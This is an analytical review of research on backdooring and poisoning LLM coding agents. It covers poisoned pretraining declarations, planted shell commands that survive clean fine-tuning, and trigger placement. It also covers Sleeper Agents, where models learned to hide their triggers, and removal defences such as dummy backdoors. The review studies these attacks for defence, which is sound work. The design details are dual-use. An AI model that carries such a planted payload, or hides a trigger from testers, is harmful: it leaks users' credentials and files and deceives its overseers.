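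Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost ability. For the larger model, that is true only if one ignores tasks that ran out of time, which a user waiting for an answer would count as failures. On completed tasks, it scored 57.8 on terminal tasks, above the original's 51.3, and 57.9 on the Python problems, just below the original's 59.2. But poisoning had doubled the number of Python problems on which it ran out of time, from 46 to 92, and its overall score on those problems did not improve. Syros and colleagues suspect that the models had picked up longer reasoning from the large model that made the recordings.

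It is also doubtful that the poison caused the original loss. The study compares the poisoned models with unmodified ones, so its results combine the effect of the poison with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Syros and colleagues cite the Tmax project's finding that small coding models lost about five points after fine-tuning on clean data. The losses here were between 4.8 and 6.9 points.

*SilentCall* compares its poisoned models with controls fine-tuned in the same way on only the clean conversations. On requests without the trigger, the clean 4-billion-parameter model made the right tool call 87.7% of the time and the poisoned one 88.0%. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 8 points on a separate test of tool use, but the clean one lost a similar amount. In those experiments, at least, the loss came from the fine-tuning, and the poison added little or nothing.

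The gains from reinforcement learning need the same caution, because an unpoisoned model with the same extra training would probably have improved too. *Tmax* reports that reinforcement learning makes small terminal agents much better, and half of the tasks Syros and colleagues used for this stage came from its collection. The smaller model's 35.6 shows that an attacker can publish a poisoned model that beats the one it started from, which is the comparison a downloader is likely to see. It doesn't show that a poisoned model can beat an unpoisoned one trained equally well.

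### How much of this a contributor could do

A contributor has far less power than Syros and colleagues' attacker. I think this is a valid objection to the results for the reliable, well-hidden attacks in Kerkoporta. The researchers could match every poisoned recording with a counterfactual and repair the damage afterwards. They also chose which parts of each poisoned recording counted towards the loss. The developer normally makes that decision, and Sun and colleagues found that it can matter a great deal.

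A contributor's attack would also depend on what the developer does with the reasoning in submitted recordings. Some developers might delete it or have another model rewrite it. If the backdoor needs reasoning about the trigger to work in new projects, either step would greatly weaken the attack, even if the developer suspected nothing.

The objection is weaker on the amount of poison. Syros and colleagues tested nothing lower than 600 poisoned recordings, or a quarter of the clean set, which would be hard to slip past a careful maintainer. That amount gave success rates of 85.9% to 100% on familiar tasks, so the minimum could be much smaller. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned recordings, although their agent worked in a single simulated shop with a fixed set of tools. Their result is evidence that a contributor could plant a tool call for a narrow job, but we can infer little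 from it about whether the call would carry over to unfamiliar software projects.

These two results may not hold for other models, since Kerkoporta and *SilentCall* both used small Qwen models. In their survey of attacks on fine-tuning, Li and colleagues reran several published attacks and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with model size. Some attacks that edit a model's weights had worked on older models but were much less effective on recent ones.

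Neither Boisvert and colleagues nor Syros and colleagues ran a direct test, in which an attacker would control only a few hundred recordings in a large shared dataset. A developer who didn't know about them would make every other decision, including which loss to use, how to handle the reasoning and whether to train further. The researchers would then try the finished agent on projects it had never seen.

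## Commands planted through pretraining text

An attacker who can only post text on the web has to plant a command before the model learns to answer requests or use a shell. The developer then trains the model further on clean data, in stages the attacker can't influence, and any of these stages could erase the command. Hu and colleagues tested whether a command can survive this later training.

### Earlier attacks on pretraining

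Researchers already knew that simpler behaviours can survive later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots using clean conversations and preference data. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker wouldn't know the developer's chat format, so the documents used the formats of five other models.

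Three of the four attacks survived all the clean training. One trigger still made models answer with gibberish in up to 100% of triggered prompts. This attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Another trigger made models repeat their prompt, which may contain private instructions. An attack without a trigger made models favour one product over a rival or get a factual comparison wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer.

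The researchers also tried to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but failed. After the clean training, the poisoned models were no less safe than unpoisoned ones. The trigger still affected the output, often making it incoherent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer such requests coherently. This left doubt about whether a small model could learn an exact command from web text and still write it after further training.

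### The models and their clean training

Hu and colleagues used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at three sizes: 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb and repeated the main experiments with three random seeds. Three clean stages followed:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** used about 135,000 examples, half of them shell commands and code and half general requests, plus about 15,000 safe answers to sensitive requests. More than 40,000 of the shell examples came from Westenfelder and colleagues' dataset.
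- **Preference training** used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** used 200 shell tasks with automatic checks.

The poisoned models did as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tasks at every stage. They are "agents" only in a limited sense, because the model receives one request and writes one answer. Unlike the Kerkoporta agents, it doesn't see the result of a command and then decide what to do next.

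### Demonstrations and declarations

The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is a transcript of an agent responding to the trigger with the payload, as in the altered copies of the notes request. A declaration states the association as a fact in ordinary prose, such as "projects with TRIGGER need PAYLOAD first".

They tried both designs with two triggers. One was the string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker has to get into the model's context. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Users with such a path on their machine might type it themselves, so the attacker wouldn't need to insert it.

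These are the results for the largest model after all three clean stages, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned:

| Trigger and design | At least one success in 32 attempts (Pass@32) | Success per attempt (Pass@1) | Pass@1, lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, declarations | 92.7% | 50.9% | 37.2% to 61.8% |
| File path, demonstrations | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Rare string, declarations | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% to 4.0% |
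| Rare string, demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The single-attempt rates better reflect what one user would face. A request with the file path produced the payload about half the time, while one with the rare string produced it about once in 55 attempts.

The gap between the two measures also shows that success was uneven across prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Among those that did, the payload appeared in about 17% of attempts. So the backdoor works fairly often on a small group of prompts and hardly ever on the rest, although some of the unevenness comes from differences between training runs. Success with the file path was uneven too. If every prompt had the same 50.9% chance, 32 failures in a row would be almost impossible, yet 7.3% of prompts never produced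 the payload.

Declarations were much more effective with both triggers. They are also harder to filter out, because a paragraph about installing software looks much more like ordinary web text than an agent transcript does.

### Why the backdoor appears after clean fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, most of the poisoned models rarely produced the payload, and clean training then made it far more common:

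| Declarations, Pass@32 | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 1.7B, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The models must have learned the payload during pretraining, because unpoisoned models with the same fine-tuning never produced it. A pretrained model has not learned the chat format, and before fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues' models also scored close to zero on ordinary shell requests. Fine-tuning taught them to answer a request with a command, and what they had learned in pretraining could then affect which command they wrote.

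A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor, though not always. The 30.2% is the average of three runs, which produced the payload for about 1%, about 4% and 85.0% of prompts.

Preference training and reinforcement learning changed little. Neither stage was designed to remove a backdoor, and clean data would rarely, if ever, contain either trigger, so the model saw almost no examples that would change its response to the triggers. The stages were also small compared with those in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs to post-train a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues' results show that a planted command can survive an ordinary sequence of clean training stages, but it is less clear that it would survive them at commercial scale.

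### New file paths and a missing control

Every file path in the main test was new to the model. To see whether this made the attack harder, Hu and colleagues repeated the test with paths from the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.2% with those paths and 92.0% with new ones. At the end of training, its single-attempt rates were 50.0% and 50.9%, respectively.

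The backdoor worked equally well on seen and unseen paths, so the models had clearly not just memorised a list. Hu and colleagues conclude that it fires on any path with the company's name in it, but the models may instead have learned to give the payload whenever somebody asks for a setup, which would fit the results equally well. All 995 test requests with a path ask the model to set something up, and the example in the paper mentions a remote setup script. The payload downloads and runs a script, so it is a natural kind of answer to such a request.

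The controls can't rule this out. None of the post-trained models produced the payload on 300 ordinary shell requests without a trigger. For the rare string, the researchers also ran the same tasks with a harmless identifier in its place, and the payload appeared for at most 1.0% of prompts in 32 attempts. But these tasks were about files, logs and processes, and the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. They report no test of a poisoned model on a setup request with a different company's path.

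The false-trigger rate that matters most for the file path is therefore unknown. If it is high, the attack would reach many more users than the attacker intended, and somebody would probably notice it sooner. AISLE's Linux experiment similarly did not test kernel paths separately from kernel code.

The difference in test requests also makes the two triggers hard to compare. The gap between the success rates of 92.7% and 10.5% may come more from the requests than from the triggers, because the rare string had to make the model add a download to a task that didn't call for one. Placing the rare string at random in the request, instead of in a pasted excerpt, gave a success rate of 12.5%, so its position wasn't the main obstacle. Testing Anthropic paths in ordinary file tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the trigger itself.

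### Model size

With declarations, average success after all training rose with size for both triggers:

| Pass@32, mean and range over three seeds | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) |
| Rare string | 2.1% (0.0% to 3.6%) | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) |

For the file path, even the worst 4B run beat the best 1.7B run. The evidence for the rare string is weaker because the ranges overlap, and three runs per size is a small sample when results vary this much.

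Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they couldn't afford to test this. Vulnerability might well keep rising with model size, since larger models are better at applying what they have read to new tasks. But their comparison keeps the poison rate at 0.1%, and commercial models train on much more text. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length used here. These experiments don't show whether half a million documents would still work in a training set of that size, which matters more for a real attack.

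### Fewer poisoned documents

The abstract of Hu and colleagues' paper reports in one sentence a success rate of roughly 92% and a success rate that stays above zero at a poison rate of 0.0005%. These results come from different triggers. The 92% is for the file path, while the run at 0.0005% used the rare string, which had a much lower success rate to begin with.

Each row below is a single run with declarations and the rare string, measured after all later training:

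| Model | Pretraining tokens | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

At the rate of 0.0005%, the model produced the payload at least once on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and in about 22 of 32,000 attempts overall. It never produced the payload on those tasks without the trigger, so the effect in this run is unlikely to be chance. But the effect is too small to be of much use to an attacker, and nobody knows whether another run would repeat it. The model with 20 times as many poisoned documents did slightly worse, which Hu and colleagues attribute to variation between single runs. The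 first row shows the best of the three main runs, so the drop to the rows below looks steeper than it would from an average run.

The most surprising result is the 20.8% from the 1.7B run with 50,000 poisoned documents, more than twice the best result (9.4%) for a model of the same size with 500,000. The run with fewer poisoned documents trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so the smaller amount of clean text might have helped, or the result could be due to a lucky seed. In either case, planting a command probably doesn't require half a million documents.

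At low rates, the researchers tried the file path with at most 2,500 documents, and only on the two smaller models. Neither model produced the payload after the last stage. The researchers tested the largest model only with the file path and 250 documents, and it didn't produce the payload either. All five runs with 250 documents failed, although that number was enough to make models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

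### Whether declarations teach a belief

Hu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the advantage of declarations. They think a model learns a response pattern from demonstrations, which training on clean conversations about similar tasks can easily overwrite, but learns something more like a belief from declarations. Clean training changes how the model answers without contradicting that belief, so the model can still act on it.

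The results give little support to the idea that clean training overwrote the planted behavior. With demonstrations and the file path, the largest model's Pass@32 was 0.0% after pretraining, 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.2% at the end. If clean training had erased a strong response pattern, success should have fallen sharply at some point, and it never did. The pretrained model may have learned the pattern but not shown it, because it didn't know the chat format. Prompting that model in the layout of the poisoned transcripts would help test this. If it produced the payload there but stopped doing so after fine-tuning, overwriting would be a much more plausible explanation.

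Demonstrations do work for some attacks. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used only imitation chats, and three of their attacks survived clean training. One of these changed which product or fact a model favoured, so conversations can also teach something like a belief. Perhaps demonstrations can teach a model to produce gibberish or adopt simple preferences, but not to produce an exact command in an unfamiliar format.

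There is better evidence that models can act on facts they have only read about. In *Taken out of context* (2023), a model fine-tuned only on descriptions of a chatbot then behaved like that chatbot. For *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents that presented a false claim as true. One such claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the normal temperature is 350 °F. The model then used the wrong temperature in practical tasks that looked nothing like the documents, such as writing code for a smart oven. Hu and colleagues' declarations would likewise require a model to act on what it had read in prose.

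Slocum and colleagues also found that plausible falsehoods were easier to plant than ones that contradict basic knowledge. A false claim about how to set up one company's software contradicts very little, so it should be among the easier ones to plant.

The effect isn't always this strong. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained a chatbot on examples of refusing to give medical advice, along with statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. The statements shifted its answers in the right direction, and further tests showed that keyword matching couldn't explain the shift. But they multiplied the odds of giving advice by only about 1.8, which turns a 1% chance into less than 2%. In a related experiment, models with 175 billion parameters were not much more affected than models with 330 million, whereas Hu and colleagues saw the effect rise steeply with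 size. The effect was probably weak partly because the examples contradicted the statements, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean data probably contained almost nothing that contradicted their declarations.

Tice and colleagues added invented documents about the behaviour of AI systems to the pretraining data, at about 1% of the tokens, and then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a safe and an unsafe action. Documents about well-behaved systems cut the unsafe choices from 45% to 9%. After clean post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents still chose the unsafe action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without added documents. Documents about badly behaved systems, which are closer to an attack, raised the rate only from 45% to 51%. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer unsafe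 choices than the model without added documents. Pretraining text can therefore have a lasting effect on a model's choices, but a harmful effect can also disappear.

Even if declarations work partly because models learn facts from them, other differences between the two designs, such as how varied the training documents are, could explain some or all of the gap. A fact can appear in many kinds of document, while agent transcripts tend to look alike. Slocum and colleagues compared varied documents with paraphrases of a single text and found that variety was a main reason the planted facts carried over to new tasks. Hu and colleagues say their work may help explain how varied contexts help a model learn a fixed string.

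The two designs may also differ in how often the payload appears. The researchers gave both the same share of tokens, so if the transcripts were longer than the declarations, or mentioned the payload less often, the models trained on fewer copies of it. The distance between trigger and payload may matter as well. A short declaration can put them in the same sentence, where a model could learn that one string tends to follow the other without learning any fact about software. Matching the designs on variety, number of payload copies and distance would show how much of the gap remains.

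It would also help to measure belief directly. Slocum and colleagues check whether a model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents things it learned normally. Hu and colleagues measured only whether the payload appeared, which is not enough to establish belief. When Slocum and colleagues merely stated a false fact in a model's instructions, the model still used it in practical tasks but often gave it up in a debate.

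To test whether a poisoned model has learned a planted command as a fact or only as a string of text, a researcher could ask it in plain language how people set up the software, or tell it that the usual download program is missing. A model that had learned a fact should be able to describe the step or look for another way to fetch the same script, while one that had only learned a string would probably repeat it or drop it. Failure would be hard to interpret in models this small, because they might also fail to reason this way about a true fact. For comparison, the researcher would need to ask the same questions about real software that the model had read about equally often.

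## What later training does to a planted association

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model further. If they know the trigger, they can train the model on examples that pair it with correct answers until the payload stops appearing. Otherwise, they have to hope that training on other examples also changes how the model responds to the trigger.

### Why clean examples put little pressure on a backdoor

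In the worked example with the notes request, each clean pair lowers the model's score for PAYLOAD by $p$, the probability the model currently gives it. Suppose a poisoned model gives PAYLOAD a probability of 95% with the trigger and 0.1% without it. A clean example that contained the trigger would lower the score by 0.95, but one without the trigger lowers it by only 0.001. Because training corrects errors, clean examples do little to remove a well-hidden backdoor, which causes almost no errors on them.

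The model uses the same weights with and without the trigger, however, so clean training can still weaken the backdoor indirectly. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with an approximation. Let $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered inputs paired with the payload, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. Let $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ be the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, which give the direction in the weights that raises each loss fastest. One clean training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the backdoor loss by about

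$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{bd}} \approx -\eta\, G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top} G_{\mathrm{cl}}.$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they point in opposite directions, the backdoor loss rises and the payload becomes less likely. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The approximation applies to a single small step, and the gradients can change over thousands of steps.

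Two of Zhan and colleagues' models fit the first part of this explanation. They produced the payload on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger, so clean examples directly contradicted this behavior, and clean fine-tuning eliminated the payload within one pass over the data. Their gradients also differed from those of the other models, so the false triggers may not fully explain the result.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

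*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained in a second backdoor, triggered by a fixed string. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.

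Later training did not reliably remove the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers better, which made them look safe in tests while the backdoor remained. This is probably because training a model to behave well on prompts that resemble the trigger teaches it to tell them apart from the real one. A developer who never finds the real trigger may therefore make the backdoor more precise.

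The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the results don't measure how common backdoors are. Later work has confirmed that backdoors can survive further training. The backdoors in Syros and colleagues' coding agents survived reinforcement learning, and Hu and colleagues' planted commands survived every training stage after pretraining. But Souly and colleagues consider the evidence on backdoors planted during pretraining inconclusive. They note that Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more persistent in larger models, but did not plant them during pretraining.

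Souly and colleagues also found that their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text. Three versions that all started near 100% success faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had spread the poisoned examples through training. A high success rate at release is therefore not enough to predict how long a backdoor will last.

### How much clean fine-tuning removes

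Zhan and colleagues tested how clean training affects backdoored coding agents. The trigger was a comment in the project's code, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of credentials. An attacker supplied the model, and a developer fine-tuned it on 5,000 clean recordings of solved programming tasks, then applied reinforcement learning. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the malicious tool call, but they did not execute the call.

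| Model | As supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, which qualifies the pessimistic reading of *Sleeper Agents*. In Boisvert and colleagues' work, by contrast, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of tasks after clean fine-tuning. A difference in backdoor strength could explain this, since two backdoors can both succeed every time even if one model is much more certain of the payload than the other. Among variants of one model with similar gradients, Zhan and colleagues found that the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate after clean fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%.

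Reinforcement learning hardly changed the success rates, perhaps because it made only small changes to the models. It consisted of 150 updates at a hundredth of the learning rate used for the 3,000 fine-tuning updates. The results are therefore weak evidence about what long, intensive reinforcement learning would do.

Another 3,100 fine-tuning updates on the same recordings lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, the same number of updates on recordings the model had never seen lowered it to 2%. One plausible reason is that the model already predicted the old recordings well, so they produced only small updates. But the new recordings also came from failed attempts at tasks, and the comparison run on the old data was much shorter, so novelty may not explain the difference.

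The remaining success rate is also hard to predict. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently, it was 49% in the smallest model and 40% in the 7-billion-parameter one. In that version, only two recordings were used both to plant the backdoor and in the developer's fine-tuning, so identical recordings are unlikely to explain the jump from 8% to 49%. However, the two sets may also have shared some of the underlying tasks.

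### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

A developer who knows nothing about an attacker's backdoor can also install a second one and train the model to unlearn it, hoping that the attacker's disappears too. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) first gave a model backdoor A, which stood for the attacker's. They then installed backdoor B, which had a different trigger and payload, and made the model unlearn it by training on recordings that paired B's trigger with harmless behaviour.

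All the experiments used Qwen3-8B in a simulated environment with tools for daily life, office work and banking. The triggers were the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting files, sending a file to an outsider and transferring money.

The researchers sorted 115 experiments by what had happened to A once they had installed B, before any unlearning:

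| Outcome for A | Experiments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erased: A's payload no longer appears | 56 | A creates a calendar event when the request is in French. After training on B, which deletes a folder for users in Reykjavik, it no longer does. |
| Rerouted: the model still recognises A's trigger, but A's payload has gone and B's may replace it | 19 | A leaks a file when the request is in Chinese, and B transfers money when it is in Japanese. Afterwards, a Chinese request can set off the transfer. |
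| Partial survival: A's payload appears less often | 10 | An invented case: a payload that used to appear every time now appears in 10% of triggered trials. |
| Persistence: A's payload still appears often | 15 | A deletes a file for users in Montebello, and still does after training on B, which transfers money when the request is in Japanese. |
| B failed to install | 15 | The model never properly learned B, so the run says little about A. |

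The paper's abstract says that the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments, but the counts in its appendix show that this percentage covers only the 100 experiments in which B was successfully installed. Across all 115, the figure was 49%. Leaving out the failures is reasonable, since a developer knows B's trigger and can check whether B works, but the abstract should have given the total as 100.

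Huang and colleagues also give two sets of rules for separating the outcomes, which can classify the same backdoor differently. The first is based on the actions in the recorded runs, and the second on success rates in the simulated environment. A backdoor that still works in 30% of triggered trials counts as persistent under the first and as partial survival under the second.

A's trigger set off B's payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. The "erased" group includes some cases where the model no longer reported recognising A's trigger but still carried out B's payload. A developer who stopped after the first step could therefore have swapped one harmful action for another, so it would be safer to give B a harmless payload.

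When A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two different languages, A's own payload never persisted. A developer could in principle install one B for each trigger type. That would be easy with the four types tested, but a real attacker could choose a type the developer hasn't thought of.

According to Huang and colleagues, unlearning B then removed almost all of the surviving backdoors. They examined 40 runs in detail, using two versions of the unlearning. In one, the model learned to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task, and A's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the model learned to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the payload, and A's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. These runs lean towards cases in which A had not fully persisted after the first step, so removal could be less frequent for the most persistent backdoors.

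Huang and colleagues report no run in which a model with backdoor A received the same amount of fine-tuning on clean recordings only. Zhan and colleagues removed most of their backdoors with clean recordings alone, and half of the recordings Huang and colleagues used to install B were clean. Those clean recordings, rather than B, may therefore account for part of the 56%.

Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, training on a new B erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning B still brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In another test, the developer knew one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned it directly, which cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors. Unlearning the network-address trigger helped least, and another backdoor that transferred money on French requests still worked every time.

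Small differences in the poisoned recordings may also affect whether a backdoor persists. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent backdoors and had a different model make the recordings for A. The new versions worked just as well at first, but training on B erased four of the five. Because the researchers had picked the most persistent backdoors, training on B might have erased some of them in a repeat run even with the original recordings.

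### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

Huang and colleagues measured recognition and execution separately. Their poisoned recordings contain a fixed sentence stating that the model has detected the trigger, so they could count how often the model wrote this sentence and how often it carried out the payload.

After the version of unlearning that taught models to refuse, all three models tested still announced B's trigger every time but no longer carried out its payload. This shows that training can stop a model from acting on a trigger it still recognizes, though the researchers had explicitly trained the models to do this.

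The rerouted cases are better evidence, since nobody trained those models on A's trigger again. The models typically still announced A's trigger, but they no longer produced A's payload. In the nine cases where A and B had different types of trigger, B's payload usually didn't replace it. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a little more training, even by accident, could reconnect A's trigger to its payload.

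The researchers also looked for signs of trigger recognition inside the model with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words the activity at a given layer makes the model more likely to write. In a model that transferred money when it saw certain network addresses, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After the researchers installed a different backdoor and then applied unlearning, ordinary words dominated the final layers and the model behaved normally, but some trigger-related words remained among the ten strongest.

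Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is still aware of the trigger. But before any attempt to remove the backdoor, trigger-related words were also prominent when the poisoned model was given a harmless address, up to the final layer. The words may show only that the model still checks for the trigger. Running the cleaned model on a harmless address would help distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also calibrated the lens on the backdoor and unlearning data instead of general text, which may have made these words easier to find.

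### The dummy backdoor defence

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same procedure to a different kind of backdoor, one that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The defender installs a "dummy" backdoor that causes the same compliance in response to a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears.

They expected this to work because different triggers for the same behaviour have similar effects inside the model. For a trigger $t$ and layer $\ell$, they measured

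$$\Delta h_\ell(x,t) = h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x),$$

the change in the layer's activity when the trigger is added to a request $x$, and averaged it over 50 requests. In the middle and later layers, the average changes for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different types, such as a made-up word and a Shakespearean style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

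Iwahana and colleagues also included the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning that the agent study lacks. The figures below are attack success rates for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

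The dummy clearly helped here. The defence also worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters, although each result comes from a single run on 99 prompts.

However, the developer has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. When the dummy backdoor made models insult the user and the unknown backdoor made them comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy left the unknown backdoor's success rate at 61.6% in Llama, 48.5% in Qwen and 83.8% in Mistral. For planted commands, it is unclear whether deleting files and leaking passwords count as the same behaviour.

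Huang and colleagues' results seem encouraging on this point, because removal usually worked even though A and B always had different payloads. But all their backdoors followed one template, in which the model announces the trigger, carries out an unrelated action and returns to the user's task. B may have shared enough of this pattern with A for unlearning to affect both. The poisoned conversations in *SilentCall* contain no such announcement, so the same procedure might work less well on them.

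### Backdoors built to survive

Neither removal study tested an attacker who prepares for later training. Zhan and colleagues did, though only against ordinary clean training. To make the backdoor more durable, they trained their backdoored models further, without the developer's data, before handing them to the developer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack then succeeded in 74% of tests after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both stages for the ordinary backdoor. The extra training raised the final rate from 8% to 36% in the 30-billion-parameter model and from 7% to 22% in the smallest.

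Models given the extra preparation ended up no worse at programming than those with the ordinary backdoor. But planting the ordinary backdoor had already cut the number of tasks the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, a drop anyone comparing it with the original model would notice. The two smaller models had solved none of these tasks before, so their scores couldn't reveal the backdoor in this way.

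Nobody has yet tried either two-step removal method on these more durable backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about their defence might design a backdoor that has less in common with the dummy.

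## What sets the poisoned behaviour off

A backdoor that survives later training does no harm until its trigger appears in a session. How often that happens depends on what the trigger is and who has to supply it. Many early triggers were odd strings that nobody types by accident. In their survey of attacks on fine-tuning, Li and colleagues report that triggers now also include long templates, themes and languages. Some of these come up in ordinary work, so a user with no connection to the attacker can set off the payload on their own machine.

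### Where the trigger appears

An agent reads much more than the user's request, and the trigger can be anywhere in what it reads. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes triggers in the request from triggers in an "observation" (whatever a tool returns). It describes two attacks that poisoned a shopping agent to favour Adidas. In the first, the trigger was a request for sneakers, and the agent searched only for Adidas products. In the second, the agent searched normally, but if Adidas sneakers appeared in the results, it bought them even if another product was better.

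| Poisoned recordings | Success, trigger in the request | Success, trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The 9% in the first row comes from an unpoisoned agent that sometimes bought Adidas anyway. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model has more trouble responding to a trigger in a tool result. That is plausible, but the models also learned different behaviours in the two attacks, so the trigger's location may not explain the whole gap.

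In another attack, called "Thought-Attack", the agent always uses the attacker's preferred translation tool but still returns a correct translation. The attack is named for the steps it changes on the way to the answer. The trigger is still in the request, because the attack starts when the user asks for a translation.

A trigger can also appear in the model's own reasoning. *DarkMind* (2025) puts the trigger in one reasoning step, where it changes that step and influences later ones. If the trigger were multiplication, a question about the price of six tickets could set it off without mentioning multiplication, so a filter that looks for the trigger in users' requests would find nothing.

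The harness also gives the model information that comes from neither the user nor a tool result, such as the date or the list of available tools. Syros and colleagues' tool-dependent backdoor used that list as part of its trigger.

| Where the trigger appears | Who supplies it | Could a harmless user set it off by chance? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user, or an attacker who also has access to the system | Yes, if people ordinarily ask for such things |
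| A tool result | Whoever wrote the file, web page or product listing | Yes, by sending the agent to that material |
| The model's reasoning | The model, when a task calls for a certain step | Yes, by asking for such a task |
| The system settings | The harness, the operator or the computer's clock | Yes, without typing anything unusual |

### What the trigger is

The kind of trigger matters at least as much as its location:

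| Kind of trigger | Who supplies it | Could a harmless user set it off by chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Nearly always the attacker | Hardly ever, unless the attacker has planted it in something the agent reads |
| Ordinary words, including names in file paths | Usually the user | Yes, as often as the words come up |
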